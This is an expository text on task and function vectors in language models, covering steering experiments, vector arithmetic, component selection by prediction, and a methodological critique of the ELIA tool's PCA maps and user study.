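The three task vectors form a triangle, and a plot can show the right plane without showing which corner makes the model follow which chain. Yan and colleagues kept the plane fixed and moved the corners. Rotating the triangle by 30° raised the divergence after steering from 0.062 to 0.075, and rotating it by 60° raised it to 0.112. Swapping two corners gave 0.143, and giving all three the wrong labels gave 0.198. Successful steering thus depends on where the vectors lie within the plane. Even with all three labels wrong, the divergence was somewhat below the unsteered value of 0.233, so a small improvement is poor evidence that a set of vectors is correct.

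The model can also represent tasks outside the plane. When Yan and colleagues added many rare chains to the training data, the model learned to predict sequences from chains it had never encountered, using directions nearly perpendicular to the plane of the three main chains. Suppressing the plane removed the entire benefit of context for the main chains but only 13% of the benefit for the new ones. Suppressing a few of the perpendicular directions removed 2% of the benefit for the main chains and nearly 100% for the new ones. On a plot with axes computed from the main chains, the new chains could all appear near the origin even though the model distinguishes them well.

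### Completing a parallelogram

Todd and colleagues tested a geometric claim about four function vectors in a pretrained model. The tasks take a list of items. First-Copy repeats the first item and Last-Copy the last, while First-Capital and Last-Capital name the capital of the first or last country. If changing the position and changing the operation are independent steps, the four vectors form a parallelogram, and three of them determine the fourth:

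$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}.$$

In GPT-J, this composed vector had an accuracy of 0.60 on Last-Capital, compared with 0.15 for the vector extracted directly from Last-Capital prompts. When the task used translation into French instead of capitals, the composed vector scored 0.06 and the extracted one 0.16. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors can be added to produce new tasks "to some extent".

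The success with capitals is also evidence against an exact parallelogram. If the four extracted vectors formed one, the composed vector would equal the extracted vector and would have the same accuracy. A PCA plot could easily hide the difference. Suppose the vectors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{First-Copy}&=(-10,-4,3), & \text{First-Capital}&=(-10,4,-3),\\
\text{Last-Copy}&=(10,-4,-3), & \text{Last-Capital}&=(10,4,3).
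\end{aligned}$$

The first two components account for 92.8% of the variance, and the plot shows a perfect rectangle. The composed vector is $(10,4,-9)$, which lands exactly on Last-Capital in the plot. In the full space, it is 12 away from Last-Capital but only 10 away from Last-Copy.

It is less clear why the composed vector should work better than the extracted one. The three simpler tasks may give cleaner vectors, because the model performs them more reliably. The composed vector may also be longer, as it is in the example (14.0 compared with 11.2), and so have a stronger effect. Rescaling the extracted vector to the same length would test this. The French result is weaker evidence about the geometry, because neither vector works well.

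This arithmetic differs from the well-known arithmetic with word vectors, where the sum is itself the answer: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". A composed function vector instead makes the model carry out an operation. Todd and colleagues point out that this operation can be one that no fixed shift between word vectors could perform. Finding antonyms is an example, because the shift from "hot" to "cold" would have to be reversed to get from "cold" to "hot".

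### Choosing components by prediction

All the plots so far use the components with the most variance, but the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained showed that a direction with little variance can determine the answer. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, rank components by a different criterion. They ran six pretrained models, including GPT-J, on prompts with five examples of a task, and computed 30 principal components from the hidden states of all tokens at all layers. For each component and layer, they then fitted

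$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma,$$

where $a$, $q$ and $s$ are the positions of an answer, its query and its separator along that component. A high $R^2$ means that the answer's position is predictable from the other two.

The best components predicted it well. In GPT-J, the average $R^2$ of the top three was between 0.95 and 0.98 on all six tasks. The lowest average for any model and task was 0.65, for English to French in Gemma-3-27B. When the answers were shuffled, the top three averaged only 0.01 or 0.02, so picking the best of many components doesn't explain the high values. In GPT-NeoX, component 9 scored high on antonyms throughout the layers, but an ordinary plot of the first two components would leave it out.

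Predicting an answer's position is different from predicting the right answer. A component that drifted steadily from the first example in the prompt to the fifth would also have a high $R^2$, and shuffling would destroy that pattern too. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, such as line breaks, and $R^2$ again fell to about zero. This makes it unlikely that the content of the whole prompt explains the high $R^2$, but it may not rule out position.

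They also intervened on four of the models, doubling the state's coordinates along the top three components at the last separator in five middle layers. For comparison, they shifted the state by the same amount along the three components with the lowest $R^2$. In GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia-12B, the answer changed in 96–100% of trials with the top components and 1–25% with the bottom ones. In Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 70% and 2% for naming an athlete's sport, and 72% and 0% for capitals. For naming the company behind a product, they were 9% and 6%, although the top components' $R^2$ on that task was 0.89. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the model relies on a component.

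The experiment counts any change of answer as an effect, which makes it weaker than the steering experiments. It shows that the model is sensitive to a direction, but not what the direction represents. A stronger version would move the separator to the position that the fitted equation associates with another answer and check whether the model gives that answer. The comparison would also be fairer if the two sets of components had similar variance, since components with a high $R^2$ may simply have more variance.

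Lee and Vijayan's three-dimensional plots of the top components show separate clusters of queries, separators and answers. Each plot covers one task, so the clusters are groups of tokens rather than tasks. To apply their criterion to a map of function vectors, a researcher would need to select one set of components for all the tasks using some prompts and test it on others.

### From small models to large ones

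The clearest results come from tasks with a known parameter. For offsets, radii and Markov chains, the researchers could calculate what the model should do at a given position, move the state there along the direction they had plotted, and compare the model's behavior with the calculation. Most language tasks have no such parameter, but a few do, such as naming the item one, two or three places after the query in a familiar list. If the vectors for these shifts lie on a line, injecting the midpoint between the one-place and three-place vectors should make the model name the item two places after the query.

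Training a model on only a few tasks also favours a simple layout. A model that has learned only to add one of 16 fixed offsets has no other tasks to represent, so a single direction can account for nearly all the variance between its task vectors. Increasing the number of offsets to 32 was enough to replace the line with a helix, and a large language model performs thousands of tasks in many formats.

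The number of tasks can determine whether a model forms a task vector. With more than about 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' model learned to look up what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, as induction heads do. This method works for unfamiliar chains and doesn't require the model to identify the chain. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the model later switched to identifying the chain, given enough training. These thresholds are specific to the model and its training, and slowing the development of the look-up method roughly doubled the lower threshold.

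Yan and colleagues also found a task for which the idea of a task vector does not hold. They hid a string of balanced brackets among random symbols, so the model sometimes had to match a bracket with one far back in the sequence. At those points, the identity of the string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. Language also has long-range dependencies, and Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text a model can summarise compactly enough for a stable task vector.

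Some evidence suggests that the triangles also appear in pretrained models. In 12 such models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, hidden states for Todd and colleagues' word tasks moved towards the corner for the right task as the prompt gained examples, though Gemma-3-4B partly departed from this pattern. But Yan and colleagues did not steer these models, so they have not shown that the similar layout has the same effect.

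*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* includes an intervention on a large model, but it concerns an intermediate fact rather than a task parameter. Gemma-2-27B completed prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," in which the answer, Ottawa, depends on an unstated country. The outputs of one pair of attention heads clustered by this country, even when the questions were about universities and telephone codes instead of cities and capitals.

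The researchers took the pair's output from a prompt about a university's calling code and inserted it into a prompt about a city's capital. If that output represented the country, the model should name the capital of the university's country. With 20 examples in the prompt, that capital ranked in the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. Without the intervention, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

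With only two examples, the outputs still grouped by country to some extent, but the intervention had much less effect. In about three prompts out of ten, the expected capital ranked around 1,000th or lower. Looking only at the cosines would therefore have overstated how much the large model uses its representation of the country after two examples. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism, so testing it alone would not have shown how cleanly the large model represents the country.

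## A worked reading of one published map

Most people who look at a map of function vectors will never move a vector themselves and have only the plot and perhaps a sentence explaining it. ELIA, a public web application, shows a user's prompt as a point in a three-dimensional PCA plot of language tasks and generates a written explanation. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) explain in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* that they built it because such analyses are too complex for most non-specialists. The tool's two other analyses estimate which words of the prompt influenced the output and trace the internal features that led to it.

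For the prompt "The capital of France is", a user might read "this prompt lies in the abstractive-tasks cluster". How much the user can learn about the model from this sentence depends on how ELIA places the prompt and what its developers tested.

### How ELIA places a prompt

ELIA analyses OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Eidt and Feldhus assembled English and German prompts for 120 task categories, with five example prompts each. They sorted the categories into six types: abstractive tasks, multiple-choice question answering, text classification, extractive tasks, named entity recognition (finding names in a text) and text generation. The abstractive tasks include naming a country's capital, translating into German and giving the next item in a sequence.

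For each example prompt $p$, they record the hidden state $h(p)$ of the last token after the last layer. The vector for a category $c$ is the average of these states:

$$m_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{p \in c} h(p).$$

They compute the averages in advance, so a new prompt requires only one run of OLMo. The tool then ranks the categories by cosine similarity between the prompt's state and each average. It computes the cosines from the full vectors and shows them beside the plot, so a user can check a suspicious neighbour without relying on the three plotted components. The ranking and the plot may still disagree, because raw cosines include the component that all the vectors share, which PCA removes.

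The vectors that Eidt and Feldhus call function vectors are averaged-state vectors, computed without selecting attention heads. Their prompts ask for a task or begin it without giving examples, unlike the prompts that Todd and colleagues used.

The choice of layer limits what the averages can do. Adding the average for capitals at the last layer would favour much the same cities whatever the country, because no later layer remains to look up the capital. The averages may still be useful for recognising what a prompt asks for.

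Some of the published example prompts ask for a task that OLMo cannot perform because the input is missing. "Is this text positive or negative?" comes with no text to classify, and "Extract all person names mentioned" comes with no names. The averages for these categories therefore reflect how OLMo processes incomplete requests. Its state could be quite different if the prompt included a real film review. Adding the missing text and checking whether each prompt stays closest to the same category would show how much this matters.

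### A check of the text against the plot

Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, writes the explanations. Such models can misdescribe a picture, so Eidt and Feldhus added an automatic check of the generated claims. The check compared claims about where a prompt lies on the PCA plot with the positions of the cluster centres, and 23 of 24 passed.

This is good evidence that the explanations describe the plot accurately, but not that the plot describes OLMo accurately, because the check takes the plot as given. If a programmer had accidentally swapped the labels for abstractive tasks and text classification, the explanation would place the France prompt among the text classification tasks, and the claim would pass because the check would use the same wrong labels. Even if the category vectors were random numbers, one centre would still be nearest to the prompt, and a sentence naming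 it would pass.

On the tool's circuit-tracing page, a claim can pass the check on weaker grounds. In one generated explanation, high activations are a sign that the model is confident in its output. The check marked this claim as verified because it fits the general principle that late layers combine information into a final output. The probability that OLMo gives to "Paris" would have measured confidence much more directly.

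### A prompt that helps define its own category

Eidt and Feldhus demonstrate the tool with the prompt "The capital of France is", which is also one of the example prompts for the country–capital category. The prompt's own state therefore makes up a fifth of the average that the tool compares it with.

To see how much this matters, write the states for the five prompts as $x_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is the category's true average and the deviations $e_i$ are independent with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. If $x_1$ is the France prompt, its difference from the category average is

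$$x_1 - m = \tfrac45 e_1 - \tfrac15(e_2+e_3+e_4+e_5),$$

which has an expected squared length of $0.8\sigma^2$. For a new prompt from the same category, the figure is $1.2\sigma^2$. The France prompt will therefore typically be about 18% closer to the average than a prompt the tool has never processed.

The effect on the ranking can be larger. Suppose the states contain no information about the task. Each state is the sum of a part shared by all prompts and a part unique to its own prompt. The shared part is three times as long as the unique part, and all the parts are at right angles to each other. The France prompt's state then has a cosine of 0.96 with the country–capital average and 0.94 with each of the other 119 averages. Country–capital ranks first only because its average includes the France prompt.

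The claim about the abstractive-tasks cluster is much less affected. If the six types are about equally large, each has around 100 example prompts, so one prompt hardly moves the centre of its type.

A fairer demonstration would leave out each prompt in turn, recompute its category's average from the other four and check which category's average is closest to the left-out prompt. With 600 prompts, about five would match their own category by chance. This test would take almost no extra computing, because Eidt and Feldhus already need all 600 states to compute the averages. A high score would show that the category vectors generalise to new prompts, although the five prompts in a category might still resemble one another mainly in their wording.

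### Comprehension in the user study

Eidt and Feldhus tested the tool with 18 students. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for the clarity of the PCA plot and 3 for the ease of use of the attribution heatmap, the lowest median in the study. In interviews, participants consistently praised the PCA plot and an interactive view of the model's circuits, and found static displays more confusing. These results are encouraging for the tool's main aim of making these analyses accessible.

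People can rate a plot as clear and still misunderstand it, so the study also included three multiple-choice questions about each page. On average, experts answered 100% of them correctly, people with intermediate experience 98%, and novices 95%.

These averages combine all the tool's pages, so they cannot show whether the participants read too much into distances on the plot. A test of this could include questions such as whether two points that touch must have nearly identical vectors, or whether OLMo must process two neighbouring tasks in the same way. The answer to both is no, but someone who can correctly name the cluster nearest to a prompt could easily get them wrong, and a plot that seems clear gives them little reason to doubt their answer.

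The conclusion about experience is also stronger than the data support. The correlation between experience with language models and comprehension was 0.30 (p = 0.23). The abstract in the conference proceedings presents the lack of a significant correlation as a sign that ELIA "effectively leveled the playing field". But with 18 participants, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little room for differences between groups. Participants often relied on the facilitator for context, which may have helped the novices most. To find out how much the generated explanations contribute, a study would have to compare people who see them with people who see only the plot.

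### Five readings of one sentence

The sentence "this prompt lies in the abstractive-tasks cluster" has at least five possible readings, each of which claims more than the one before.

| Reading | Published evidence | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The point is nearest to the abstractive centre on the plot | supported by the faithfulness check | distances to the plotted centres |
| The prompt's state resembles those of abstractive prompts | partly supported by the cosine scores | ranking with the prompt left out of its category's average |
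| Abstractive tasks form a cluster | not tested by the faithfulness check or user study | silhouette score for the 120 averages, with shuffled type labels as a baseline |
| They cluster because of what the tasks require | not tested by either | the same tasks in several wordings |
| OLMo processes them in a similar way | not tested by either | causal effects of heads, and injection at a middle layer |

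The first two readings are enough for someone who wants to know which example prompts are similar to their own. The other three are claims about how OLMo represents tasks, and a novice could easily take the sentence to mean any of them.

#### Whether the abstractive tasks form a cluster

Every prompt has a nearest centre, even one that asks for something outside all 120 categories. To say that a prompt lies in a cluster, the researcher needs to show that its distance from the centre is typical for that type, and that the type is separate from the others in the full space.

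The share of variance explained by the three plotted components would help readers judge how much the plot leaves out. If all 120 category averages were equally far apart, three components would explain only 2.5% of the variance. Explained variance of 20% would therefore be evidence of structure, but the plot would still leave out most of the differences between categories.

ELIA's 120 averages are much better suited to a shuffled-label test of task families than the sets of 6 or 18 tasks in earlier studies.

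Users can also do a rough check with the similarity scores. If the types are equally large, about 16% of the categories other than country–capital are abstractive. If seven of the ten categories ranked after country–capital are abstractive, the prompt is close to the abstractive type in the full space as well as on the plot. If only one or two are, the ranking is not evidence of an abstractive cluster around this prompt.

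#### Unfinished sentences and questions

Even a real cluster could reflect the grammar of the prompts more than the tasks. Of the six example prompts that Eidt and Feldhus print for abstractive tasks, four are unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is" and "After 'Monday' comes". None of their examples for question answering, text classification, extractive tasks or named entity recognition is an unfinished sentence. After an unfinished sentence, the next token should be a particular word, whereas after a question mark it may be a line break or the start of a longer answer. This difference should be especially large after the last layer, where the state directly determines the next token.

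Four prompts would give a first indication of whether form or content matters more:

| | Unfinished sentence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | The capital of France is | What is the capital of France? |
| Geography | The largest ocean is | Which is the largest ocean? |

ELIA classifies capitals as an abstractive task and the question about oceans as question answering. If both unfinished sentences fall among the abstractive tasks and both questions fall elsewhere, the cluster mainly reflects sentence form. Form is a poor explanation if the prompts instead group by topic, with both prompts about capitals among the abstractive tasks and both prompts about oceans with question answering. A convincing test would need many such sets of prompts, preferably in both languages.

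The extractive tasks have a similar problem. The printed examples are questions about whether "running" is an adjective or a verb, "tree" is living or non-living, and "happiness" is concrete or abstract. All three have the same pattern, and the alternative prompts all begin with "Classify". This shared wording alone could produce a tight extractive cluster.

The type names can also mislead users. The printed prompts for multiple-choice question answering, such as "What is 15 multiplied by 8?", contain no answer options. A user who knows that multiple-choice prompts produce distinctive function vectors might wrongly use that finding to explain this cluster. It is also debatable whether naming a capital belongs with translation rather than with other geography questions.

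#### Whether OLMo processes the tasks alike

Injecting the average vector for capitals at a middle layer could show whether it makes OLMo name capitals. The abstractive type as a whole has no equivalent test because its tasks require different answers to the same input, so we can't predict what the average of all the abstractive vectors should make OLMo do. If OLMo does process these tasks alike, two abstractive categories should share more of their causally important heads than an abstractive category and an extractive one do.

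Even a successful injection can be misleading if the example prompts are too narrow. *The imposters among us*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B had to move a given number of months forward. Vectors from prompts with only a few different months were extremely stable, with cosines of at least 0.99 between separate halves of the prompts, compared with 0.98 for the full set of months. Injecting these vectors tripled the model's accuracy on prompts without examples, but they encoded the different task of naming a month next to the given one, whatever the number of steps.

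ELIA's five prompts per category could allow the same kind of mistake. The two printed prompts about capitals use France and Japan, where the capital is also the largest city. A vector that made OLMo output a country's largest city would pass an injection test with either country. Australia, Turkey and Canada would be better test cases because their capitals are not their largest cities. For Australia, an output of Canberra rather than Sydney would mean the vector makes OLMo output the capital.

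These tests need not make ELIA harder to use. The developers could run them once and limit the generated explanation to what the tool measures for each prompt. For the France example, it could read: "Of 120 categories, this prompt is most similar to naming capitals, which we count as an abstractive task. The plot shows only part of the differences between categories." To support the first sentence, the tool should calculate similarity using an average that excludes the prompt.
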